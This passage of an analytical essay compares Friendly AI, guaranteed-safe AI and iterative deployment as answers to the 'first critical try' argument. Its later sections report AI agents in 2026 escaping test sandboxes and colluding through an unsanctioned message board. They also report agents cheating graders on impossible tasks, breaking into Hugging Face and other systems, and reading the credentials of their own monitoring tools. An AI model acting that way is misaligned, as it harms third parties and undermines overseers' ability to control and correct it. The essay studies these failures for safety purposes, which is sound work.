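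A reader later pointed Muehlhauser to some passages that come close, and he added them to the post in October 2014. In October 2008, Yudkowsky wrote of "provably correct Friendly AI" without explaining what he meant. In a comment the same month, he mentioned a Friendly AI that "(provably correctly) self-improves". In December 2008, he described programmers who create a mind capable of "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modifications", and called this "the only way I can see" to hit a target narrow enough for Friendly AI.

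The comment about self-improvement fits his later account well, because it is about how a system changes itself. The December passage is mostly about self-modification too, but "noncatastrophic" is a strange word for a property of code alone, and a reader could easily take it as a guarantee about the world. The unexplained phrase from October could refer to either the code or the world.

The claim that proof was *necessary* is harder to reconcile with the 2026 essay. In December 2008 Yudkowsky could see no alternative to proof, and in 2013 MIRI said that an unproved system definitely wouldn't work. By 2022 Yudkowsky was saying that he did not ask for provable alignment. Around 2013 MIRI seems to have believed that proof was necessary but would not be enough, which is a consistent position. The 2026 essay denies only that proof would have been enough. Critics who say that MIRI expected a mathematical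 guarantee of a good outcome are wrong, but MIRI did say that nobody should build a self-improving AI without proofs. Its position on that point seems to have changed, which the essay doesn't mention.

### From proof to a halt

Yudkowsky's 2008 rule about safe ground applied to his own work. Legg's objection shows that the rule protects people only if everybody follows it. A project that stops because it has no proof gains little if another project carries on and kills everyone.

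For years Yudkowsky and his colleagues did not think restricting AI worldwide was a realistic aim. The table of contents of *Creating Friendly AI* marks regulation and relinquishment (giving up the technology) with a minus sign and "selective support" with a plus. The 2010 paper mentions a proposal by Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, for global restrictions on dangerous technologies. Yudkowsky and his colleagues answered that a restrictive treaty would be hard to enforce because of AI's benefits and the competitive advantages it would bring. That was part of their case for working on Friendly AI instead.

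By 2021 Yudkowsky had little hope left for either route. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a conversation from that year, he said there was "no obvious winnable position". He blamed technical difficulties more than social ones. He thought that even if a few projects or major governments cooperated, they could not stop somebody else from building AGI three months or two years later. His questioner replied that this sounded like a large-scale coordination problem. The two descriptions are compatible, because if nobody knows how to build a safe system, cooperation among a few careful projects is not enough and everyone has to refrain from building one.

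Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, drew that conclusion in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anybody builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, it will kill everyone, and they want governments to agree on a worldwide halt. They still rely on the claim that people will not get a second chance, but their case for a halt needs only premises 1 and 2 and the judgement that no available method is good enough. Because it does not depend on premise 3, people can accept it whether they think proof will never work for AI or think it will work in thirty years and want the time to find it.

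AI's benefits still give every country a reason to cheat on a treaty, which is the difficulty described in the 2010 paper. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that winning an AI race would bring no advantage, because the system would kill the winners too. That answer can persuade only governments that already accept premise 1.

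## How guaranteed-safe AI uses the argument, and how the two differ

Friendly AI required a system whose goals people could locate, describe and trust. Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI try to avoid that requirement. They allow for an AI system that nobody understands, or even a hostile one, and want people to act on its output only when the output comes with a proof of safety. The proof has to cover what the output will do in the world, so it needs a model of much more than a chip. But as Tegmark and Omohundro point out, people can check the proof without knowing anything about the motives of the system that produced it.

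### How much of the case depends on a final error

Tegmark and Omohundro rely on the first-critical-try argument more heavily than the later texts. They start from "the possibility of human extinction", citing warnings by AI researchers and business leaders. They conclude that designers need a "security mindset", which means assuming that an intelligent opponent is looking for any weakness. They think malicious AGIs will very likely find and exploit a weakness if no proof of safety exists. A proof would hold against all of them, because "no matter how superintelligent an AI is, it can't do what's provably impossible".

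This supports premise 2 even if no system ever behaves differently in a test. Testers can try only a tiny share of the possible attacks, and an attacker needs to find only one they missed. By itself, though, this is an argument for better security, since companies often recover from break-ins and repair their software afterwards. It becomes an argument for never running an unproven AGI only when combined with the danger of extinction.

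Several of their proposals would be worthwhile even if no AI system could do irrecoverable harm. They want software that provably admits nobody without valid credentials, and they note that for 15 years the code guarding US nuclear missiles against unauthorised launch was eight zeros. They also want AI companies to show that a product is safe before releasing it, as drug companies must. But drug companies show this with clinical trials, so the comparison supports demanding strong evidence, not necessarily proof.

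Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the argument more briefly. They write that many experts think advanced AI could "threaten the survival of the human species, or lead to our permanent disempowerment", and they cite Bostrom's 2002 paper and Yudkowsky's 2001 text, among others. Permanent disempowerment is the error that premise 1 refers to, but they only summarise the reasons to expect it in three short points.

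"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" opens with an argument from safety-critical engineering. Aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices must pass very strict certification. Some AI systems may soon be at least as critical, so their developers should meet standards at least as strict. Someone could accept this argument and still think that humanity will survive every AI accident and learn from it, as it does with air crashes.

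They make a fuller case against testing. A self-driving car might cover a million miles without anyone intervening, but that record may no longer apply if other drivers get used to the car and drive more aggressively around it. Someone could also give an AI model a backdoor that makes it misbehave only in response to a secret trigger, and use cryptography to make the backdoor very hard to detect. They also give the strategic reason for premise 2, that a system might behave well only in tests.

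"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" expects model-based guarantees to be needed from level 3 upwards on the AI Safety Levels, a scale that Anthropic introduced in 2023. Level 3 covers systems that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show a low level of autonomy. Such a system could be far too weak to disempower humanity, so the paper calls for guarantees well before the first critical try.

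Dalrymple's statement for ARIA also argues mainly from the unreliability of testing. He believes that future AI could "transformatively enhance or threaten human civilisation at a global scale", which leaves open whether civilisation could recover. He thinks testing will be "insufficiently reliable for certification", and one of his examples is Go, where even AI systems far stronger than any person can fail in surprising ways. He concedes that formally verifying a fully general AI may be impossible.

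Much of the case for guaranteed-safe AI therefore holds even if premise 1 is false. Ordinary engineering reasons are enough to want proofs for power grids and DNA synthesisers, but they can't justify Tegmark and Omohundro's ban on running any AGI without a proof, which depends on premise 1.

### What gets checked before anyone acts

The check combines a world model, a specification and a verifier. The verifier works out whether the results the world model predicts stay within the specification and, if they do, issues a certificate that others can check.

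Suppose a laboratory asks an AI system to design a DNA sequence. The world model describes how sequences relate to disease, and the specification sets an upper limit on the risk that the new sequence could help someone make a pathogen. If the verifier can't show that the risk is below the limit, the laboratory doesn't make the sequence. It will sometimes throw away a harmless design for lack of a proof, which wastes money but doesn't make anyone less safe.

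Tegmark and Omohundro would build such checks into hardware. They describe a terrorist group that uses an AGI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make the DNA, and spreads the virus with drones. In their plan, the design software, the computer chips, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each work only with a proof of safety. However, if every check used the same definition of harm, any harm missing from that definition would get through all of them.

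People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could predict human behaviour both accurately and in a form that others can read. They suggest that the model instead list a range of things a person might do, and that the verifier show that the output is safe for all of them. For a self-driving car, the range might include a pedestrian who steps into the road without looking. A wider range is more likely to include what people actually do, but it leaves fewer actions the verifier can approve. If the range included a pedestrian stepping out at any moment and any distance, the car could hardly move.

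The problem is worse for a system that talks to people. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* says the approach is meant for systems that may be unsafe to interact with directly, because they could model and exploit human psychology. A critic asked how anyone would write down a range of human reactions that is certain to include the real ones, or a specification that rules out manipulation. The critic suspected that the proposal amounts to using such systems only for tasks with formally checkable answers, and asked what fraction of valuable work that would leave. It might leave a lot of software and engineering design, but an AI adviser or negotiator would be very hard to approve.

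### Errors that people could still correct

Dalrymple and colleagues don't expect the world model to be perfect. They want to monitor the AI system while it runs and compare the results with the model's predictions. If the two disagree, the operators can disable the system. Switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, so they also want a trustworthy backup that can bring the car to a safe state. Permission to run can also expire, after which the system stops unless it passes verification again.

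They give a simple formula for the risk that remains. If the world model has at most a chance *ε* of being wrong at each step, a system with a proof of safety for *n* steps will really be safe with a probability of at least

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

If *ε* is one in 100,000, this is about 99% for a thousand steps and 37% for 100,000. The same arithmetic made a million rewrites so dangerous for Friendly AI. Shorter permissions don't help by themselves, because a hundred runs of a thousand steps add up to 100,000 steps. They help if people use the pauses to find errors in the model and so make *ε* smaller for the next run.

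The guarantee in guaranteed-safe AI is relative to a world model, so monitoring is still useful for testing that model. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called monitoring an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This is a fair complaint about the name, since most people would expect something called guaranteed safe to be safe in the world as it is.

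Guaranteed-safe AI includes monitoring, so it doesn't treat every error as final. The operators of a power grid can learn from an alarm if it comes early enough, the backup works, and nothing irreversible has happened. These conditions could all fail for a superhuman system. An organism that reproduces in the wild keeps spreading after the AI that designed it is switched off, and a system that has persuaded its operators to ignore alarms is no longer under anyone's control. For outputs like these, the proof and its assumptions have to be right the first time.

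### Whether a proof can reach the physical world

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls two critiques the most substantive: Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* and Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Dickson argues that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that statements about the physical world are at best estimates.

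One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that certain bugs would not make the landing software fail. They proved nothing about the landing itself, or about whether a transistor might break. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for roughly 20% of the failure risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

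He thinks biology is much further out of reach. He argues that to predict precisely what a new virus would do to people, scientists would have to simulate the virus inside a human body over several years. In 2022, researchers managed to simulate 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Scientists would also need to know the body's starting state. A map of about a millionth of a human brain took Google's scientists years and filled 1.4 petabytes.

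Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that a machine matches the one in the proof, since it might have a manufacturing fault or a hidden backdoor. He concludes that such proofs would require continuous physical inspection. He doubts that AI will solve these problems in time. Human experts have already spent millions of hours on them, so he expects that only a superintelligent system could solve them, which is the kind of system the proofs are supposed to protect people from.

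Omohundro replied that engineers have precise rules for building bridges and know when the rules apply, and that the results are much better than rough approximations that hold for a short time. An AI system could design a bridge and supply a proof, which anyone could check, that the design follows the rules. Another reader objected that the rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand. Somebody who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule and look for cases the rules don't cover.

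That objection is strong, and Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practices would probably not withstand powerful adversaries. He wants proofs that cover every attack available to a specified class of attackers. But people would have to specify the class, and a superhuman attacker might have a method they didn't think to include.

The discussion turned to the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which collapsed in 2024 after a container ship lost power and hit it. A reader asked how anyone could prove that a ship won't lose power. Omohundro answered that in general nobody can prevent physical failures, but engineers can bound their probability and limit the damage, for example with an anchor that drops automatically when the ship's systems fail. These are sensible measures, but in this answer Omohundro largely concedes Dickson's main point.

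Omohundro also said that proofs about which DNA sequences are safe were not what he and Tegmark mainly had in mind. However, their 2023 paper does propose design software that would reject any biochemical design that wasn't provably safe for humans. Dalrymple and colleagues mention an easier aim, a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. People could build that without simulating a body, but it would not protect against new pathogens, which a superhuman designer would be more likely to produce.

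Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on ARIA's programme, objected that Dickson had misdescribed the approach. He wrote that it doesn't require a failure rate of zero, because the specification can include probabilities. The definition Dalrymple and colleagues give does allow this. But a bound of one in a million is still a claim about the world, and Dickson points out that engineers usually get such figures from past failures. There will be no record of past failures for the critical try.

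Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. One of their answers is that the worst scenarios involve AI systems that reliably carry out complicated plans, which would be possible only if sufficiently accurate models of the world were possible. This only partly answers the objection, because an attacker needs to predict just one route to success and can change course along the way, whereas a verifier has to be right about everything it approves. Humans might also be unable to read or check the attacker's model.

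Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI also argue that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world. That is true, but it doesn't show that their own assumptions will be good enough for a superhuman system.

### ARIA's change of course

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, the £59 million programme that Dalrymple set up at ARIA. ARIA originally wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. The first version of the plan, published in early 2024, also had a political aim. If gatekeepers worked in places such as power grids, people might agree that powerful AI should be used only through them, which would turn the conclusion of the first-critical-try argument into a general rule.

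By late 2025 ARIA had changed the plan. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple said that the last four or five leading models had all been more capable than he expected. Shortly before applications closed, he cancelled a competition for a team that would train specialised AI for the programme, because he now expected ordinary models to gain many of the same abilities anyway.

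The programme also dropped a planned round of projects on physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper gives little protection if people can get an equally dangerous system without one, which is the problem Legg raised about Friendly AI.

Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, then took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme has moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools that AI agents can use to write and check proofs. Its first application is cybersecurity. An earlier American project, HACMS, had shown that formally verified software could withstand sustained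 attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter with people on board. But the work required grew steeply with the size of the software, and Ammann hopes that AI will change this.

In August 2026 ARIA merged its 14 research areas into seven, as The Sociable's *UK ARIA announces 7 research opportunities to hack humans, nature & climate* (2026) reported. Mathematics for Safe AI, which Dalrymple founded, became part of Trust Everything, Everywhere. In a note on Dalrymple's 2023 statement, ARIA says that the beliefs in it still hold, that the work continues in full, and that the move affected no active funding. So the merger changed much less than the earlier revisions did.

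By late 2026 ARIA was backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. They test whether AI can help prove the correctness of real-world software and hardware, including systems for containing AI agents and code on millions of Android devices. Another call for proposals opened on 4 September. Its teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group will attack each verified system, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. In its call for cybersecurity projects, ARIA acknowledges that this work does not cover some kinds of attack, which need other defences.

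This is much less ambitious than checking everything that a superhuman system does. Verified software can remove some of the ways such a system might seize computers, power grids or weapons, though it can't show that the system is safe. It therefore makes the decisive strategic advantage in premise 1 harder to get. It also leaves plenty of room for trial and error, since the testers' attacks are survivable and the developers can learn from them.

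The plan still depends on AI systems that are cooperative enough to help. Ammann says nobody needs to trust them blindly, because a small program can check their proofs. But one of her open questions is whether leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. A proof checker limits the damage an untrustworthy AI can do, but it can't make the AI write a useful specification.

### The two programmes compared

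| | Friendly AI | Guaranteed-safe AI |
|---|---|---|
| Which error is final | A wrong or damaged goal in a system that people can no longer correct | An approved output that does irreversible harm or takes control away from people |
| When the critical moment comes | When the system becomes too powerful to correct, and again at each later rewrite of its code | Each time people act on an output whose harm they could not undo |
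| What the proof covers | That each rewrite keeps the system's goals, given a model of the chip | That the effects stay within a specification, given a model of the world |
| What people or the system can learn by trial | Facts, tactics and, in some versions, what people value | Errors in the model and the specification, while the harm is limited and people keep control |
| What happens after the first success | The system protects its own goals and can align its successors | People verify each new system or output, perhaps at a lower cost |

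The last row matters most for the total risk. Friendly AI aimed at one success that would make later ones much easier, so the series of critical tries might end. Guaranteed-safe AI has no point at which the series would end. Dalrymple and colleagues expect each new system to take less work to verify once good specifications and methods exist, but that doesn't necessarily make the checks more accurate, and people would have to keep getting them right for as long as they use powerful AI.

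On the other hand, guaranteed-safe AI doesn't require anyone to hand over control permanently. It also gives rivals a way to check on each other, which Friendly AI lacked. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to nuclear treaties, which countries have accepted partly because each side could verify what the other was doing. Dickson's question about whether the machine matches the proof applies here too, since a government could show inspectors one machine and run another.

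Some critics think neither kind of proof is possible. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who very much doubted that anyone could prove in advance that a realistic AGI would stay close to its initial goal. He added that a proof based on today's physics might become irrelevant when physical theories change. Dalrymple and colleagues answer the second point well by requiring that the system stay within conditions where current theories are known to be accurate. But they admit that even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on the state of human cells.

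### One missing harm in both designs

Suppose an AI system develops a crop treatment that makes everyone exposed to it permanently infertile. The people who defined harm had listed death, disease and injury but hadn't thought of infertility.

Under guaranteed-safe AI, the verifier approves the treatment, and its proof is valid. The best chance to catch the mistake is earlier, when people review the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to find cases in which two draft specifications disagree. If another draft ruled out any lasting loss of a bodily function, the comparison could find a treatment like this one and expose the gap.

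Once farmers start using the treatment, monitoring can catch the infertility only if the world model failed to predict it. In that case, operators who track births will see the numbers fall below the prediction and can stop the treatment. If the model predicted the infertility correctly, the monitor will raise no alarm, because it only checks whether events match the prediction and can't detect that people forgot to forbid infertility.

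The limits on use are then the main protection. If the permission covers one region for one season, doctors may notice the problem while the rest of the world is unaffected. People can refuse to renew the permission and add infertility to the specification. The treatment has done terrible and permanent harm to those exposed, but humanity can learn from it. If farms everywhere had used it at once, there might be too few fertile people left for the correction to matter. A hostile system might aim for that outcome by choosing a treatment whose effects appear only after it has spread.

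Under Friendly AI, the same omission would be in the system's goal. The system might value long and healthy lives but give no weight to people's ability to have children. The proofs about its rewrites would be valid, and the rewrites would preserve the omission. While the system is weak, people could reject the treatment it proposes and change its goal. Later it would have a reason to prevent that change, since a system with a new goal would do less for the old one. If it understood this early enough, it might not propose the treatment until nobody could stop it.

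The version of Friendly AI that aims at what people would want if they knew more could recover in another way. It could learn, by observing people and asking them, that most of them care about being able to have children. It could then correct the omission itself, even after it had become too powerful for anyone else to correct it. This works only if the builders gave it the right method for working out what people want. If the method left out the wish for children, the system would find nothing to correct, and people could no longer change it.

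## What releasing language models step by step has shown

Both kinds of proof depend on what people thought to write down, and people often discover what they left out only when a system is in use. In iterative deployment, developers release systems in stages so that they can find and correct such omissions. Companies that build language models have worked this way since 2022, and their releases provide evidence of how well correction works without proof.

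### The case for learning from release

OpenAI accepts much of the first-critical-try argument and offers gradual release as an answer. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), it wrote that it wanted to learn from less powerful versions of the technology to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. It thought planning without experience was very difficult, since most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. A gradual transition would also give people and governments time to adapt while the stakes were low. If this works, experience makes the assumptions behind a later critical try more likely to be true, and stronger defences may postpone that try. OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans if the dangers of release came to outweigh the benefits.

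Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explained what the method assumes. The company had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. If it did, developers could prepare only by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous. OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and concludes that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

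That conclusion requires more than steady progress. A system's opportunities can change suddenly even if its abilities grow smoothly, for instance when a developer first lets it run a research programme. OpenAI partly allows for this by calling lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and it lists an "irrecoverable loss of human thriving" among the possible harms. It might test the riskiest systems only in secure settings, limit them to trusted users, or release tools made by an AI system instead of the system itself. It also hopes that future AI will make formal verification practical on a large scale.

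OpenAI cited GPT-2, a language model it at first withheld in 2019, as an example of its older approach. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputed this history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. He said the gradual release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment. If he is right, a developer can be cautious and still learn from release by taking slower steps.

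### Catching misalignment instead of ruling it out

*Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay from Anthropic, applies trial and error to training a model as well as releasing it. The author thinks AI may soon automate much of AI research, and doubts that anyone will understand alignment well enough by then to predict whether a particular attempt will succeed. The author therefore recommends that developers focus on noticing failures and trying again.

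They would audit a model several times during training, for example by examining its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If an audit found a warning sign, they would look for the probable cause, go back to an earlier stage of training, and change what came after it. They would repeat this until no warning signs remained, then release the model gradually and keep watching it. If they kept failing in the same way, they would change plans and explain why the problem looked so hard. Anthropic had already done something like this on a small scale. Partly trained versions of its Claude 3.7 model cheated on programming tasks, and Anthropic partly fixed the problem by adjusting the training.

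The author does not trust any single method but expects about half a dozen well-built ones together to catch potentially catastrophic misalignment in an early AGI. To get past them all, a system would have to hide its intentions in both its written reasoning and internal workings, and tell real opportunities from many fake ones, without being much more capable than the people checking its work. Researchers can test the methods on deliberately misaligned models. If one gets through, the methods need improvement, but catching them all is only indirect evidence of safety because there are many possible misaligned models that nobody built.

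Repeated attempts also favour models that can evade the audits. The essay's estimate of how soon this becomes a problem ranges from a handful of attempts with poor methods to thousands with excellent ones, and it depends on how common misalignment is to begin with. Suppose the audits catch 99% of misaligned models and never flag an aligned one. If half of all training attempts produce an aligned model, a model that passes has about a 1% chance of being misaligned. If only one attempt in a hundred does, that chance rises to about 50%.

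The developer would need about two attempts in the first case and about fifty in the second. So a long series of failures is a reason to distrust the model that finally passes, even if the audits haven't become less reliable. The calculation assumes that the developer learns nothing from each failure. A developer who finds and removes the true cause would do better.

The author acknowledges that this approach "largely gives up on the ability to make highly-confident, principled arguments for safety". It also applies only up to a certain level of AI ability, because systems far better than people at reasoning about AI safety might get past the audits in ways no human tester would think of. The author hopes that by then, trustworthy AI systems of roughly human ability will be doing much of the safety research.

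### Two faults in public chatbots

Microsoft opened a preview of a chatbot for its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023. Within days, users were publishing conversations in which it insulted or threatened them. It told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* journalist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft said that long conversations could confuse the system, and on 17 February it limited users to five questions per conversation. The limit made the behaviour much rarer without removing its cause. A year later, users got the chatbot, by then called Copilot, to demand their worship, and Microsoft added more safeguards.

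Microsoft had an earlier warning. It had tested the chatbot in India, and in November 2022 a user complained on one of the company's support forums that the chatbot was rude.

OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. On 24 April 2025 it began to release an update that made the model flatter users and agree with almost anything, including one user's decision to stop taking medication. After users complained, OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April. In a review published on 2 May, it found that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, which is the kind of novelty Kokotajlo worries about. One change rewarded answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and the other results were good, so it released the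 update. It later added tests for flattery to its release process.

The model still tended to flatter users after the rollback. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that flattering answers had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% in its tests. It also withdrew GPT-4o, but brought it back within days because so many users objected. Both faults were easy to correct because a developer that runs a model on its own computers can change it for everyone at once. But the developer may be reluctant to withdraw a model that people have grown attached to.

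### The breach of Hugging Face

The most serious error in the record happened during internal testing. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran tens of thousands of copies as agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, and tried to isolate each one. Some escaped, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

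Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood went to OpenAI to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a service that OpenAI had not provided for that purpose. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given a task that was mistakenly impossible, and were looking for a way to trick the program that would score them. They seem to have joined the attack mainly to learn how that program worked.

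According to OpenAI's technical report, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. These impossible tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

The agents gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private collections of source code. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, as Dubach recounts. It then closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It found no sign that anyone had altered public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Replacing the credentials made the stolen ones useless, but Hugging Face could not undo the exposure of its private code. Safeguards on commercial AI models also hindered the recovery, because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face reconstructed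 the attack with a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity in its systems led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July it found credentials matching those stolen from Hugging Face. It told Hugging Face that day and made the news public on 21 July.

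OpenAI could have acted much earlier, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out. The company's report describes these signs:

- In May, agents in training began to leave messages for one another. By 26 May some had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed at about that time.
- On 27 June, an alert led staff to the agents' message board. The staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop the test.
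- On 5 July, after heavy activity had crashed the service the agents were using, staff found that somebody had taken control of it. They shut it down, repaired the flaw they had found and resumed testing on 7 July.

Early on 8 July, agents reached the internet again by another route. OpenAI had fixed a flaw in its software but had not changed the behaviour of the agents that found it.

OpenAI traces the agents' use of a message board to training runs in May and June, for models it did not plan to release. When it reviewed the records, it found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program found a way to read it, copied it and received the reward. Agents tried to get around a task's limits more often as training went on.

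In July, OpenAI described a new model that it was using internally. Earlier models had stopped when they ran into the limits of their environment, but this one often kept trying and looked for ways out. Experience with the earlier models had not prepared the company for this, because developers who had watched models give up at a barrier had learned little about how strong it needed to be.

### Incidents that took months to come out

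OpenAI's models hacked four services besides Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). An agent accessed a Medicare portal on 18 June 2026, but the government did not learn of it until 10 September, 84 days later. Even if an intrusion does little harm, the owners of a system cannot check for damage until they know about it.

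Anthropic had similar failures. On 30 July 2026, it disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that one model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. A few days later, CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) described further unauthorised actions by both companies' models, again during security tests. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had halted outside security tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

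*Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic found a fourth case of a model entering another organisation's systems. A newly discovered case may be an old failure that the company found by searching its records.

The same caution applies to the totals. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Its complaint says that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times but had disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested these claims. According to Inc. Russia (2026), OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety and says that every large developer faces such risks. The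 figures differ so much that they must be counts of different things, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. But they suggest that the well-known cases are a small part of the record.

### Two pauses and a shelved release

After the breach, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* also attributes the pause to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability on OpenAI's own scale. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had meant "great cost and delays to frontier research".

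The new measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got limited internet access through a configuration error and contacted an outside chatbot. According to California's complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. If this is true, detection had become much faster since the summer, but stopping a run still depended on people. Under rules OpenAI had published in August, staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

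OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, and OpenAI repaired these flaws before resuming training. The company said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors", which leaves open whether there were harder routes.

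METR and Redwood had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. They reported on 22 October that agents could have used one of these weaknesses to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its products, but the two groups had not checked the fixes.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release to the public in October. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI found the fault before release and accepted a commercial loss. It also gave up whatever it would have learned from the model's users, so at this step it was relying on testing instead of release to find faults. By November there were reports that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had been delayed, though OpenAI had not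 confirmed any connection with the security incidents.

### How long it took to respond

| Case | From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing's chatbot | Preview opens, 7 February 2023 | Microsoft limits conversations, 17 February | 10 days |
| GPT-4o | Release of the update begins, 24 April 2025 | Rollback begins, 28 April | 4 days |
| Hugging Face, first signs | An OpenAI team notices unauthorised internet access, about 26 May 2026 | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach, 20 July | About 8 weeks |
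| Hugging Face, attack | Attack begins, 11 July 2026 | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach, 20 July | 9 days |
| Medicare portal | Access, 18 June 2026 | The government learns of it, 10 September | 84 days |
| Anthropic's security tests | Earliest tests involved, April 2026 | Public disclosure, 30 July | 3 to 4 months |
| September escape | OpenAI detects it, 20 September 2026 | Human reviewers step in | 2 hours, according to California |

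Some of these delays end when the fault was repaired and others when somebody was told about it, so the comparison is rough. Still, the two faults in public chatbots became known within days, while the Medicare access and the intrusions by Anthropic's models took months. This gives advocates of release some support, because a public chatbot has millions of users who can notice faults and complain. An agent in an internal test may have no human observer, although automated monitoring can make up for that. If California's account is right, OpenAI detected the September escape within minutes.

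User complaints don't help with errors that happen before release. The Hugging Face breach, the intrusions by Anthropic's models and the September escape all happened during testing or training. The same accidents could have happened even if the developers had never released the models.

In several cases, someone noticed the problem early, but the company carried on. A user in India complained about Bing, testers had doubts about GPT-4o, and OpenAI's staff found the message board two weeks before the attack. These cases fit Christiano's view that the main difficulty is institutional. Additional survivable trials would not have helped much, because the companies already had the warnings and needed to act on them.

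### How close the agents came to preventing correction

People survived all of these errors, and several led to better tests, stricter isolation or closer monitoring. No system stopped its developer from correcting it, but in OpenAI's case the agents got hold of some of the tools that correction depends on.

On 19 July, agents gained extensive control over part of OpenAI's research systems. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised an alert earlier that day. OpenAI's staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert, and the agents did not prevent this. By 23 July the company believed it had shut down all work with the family of models responsible, but it later found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

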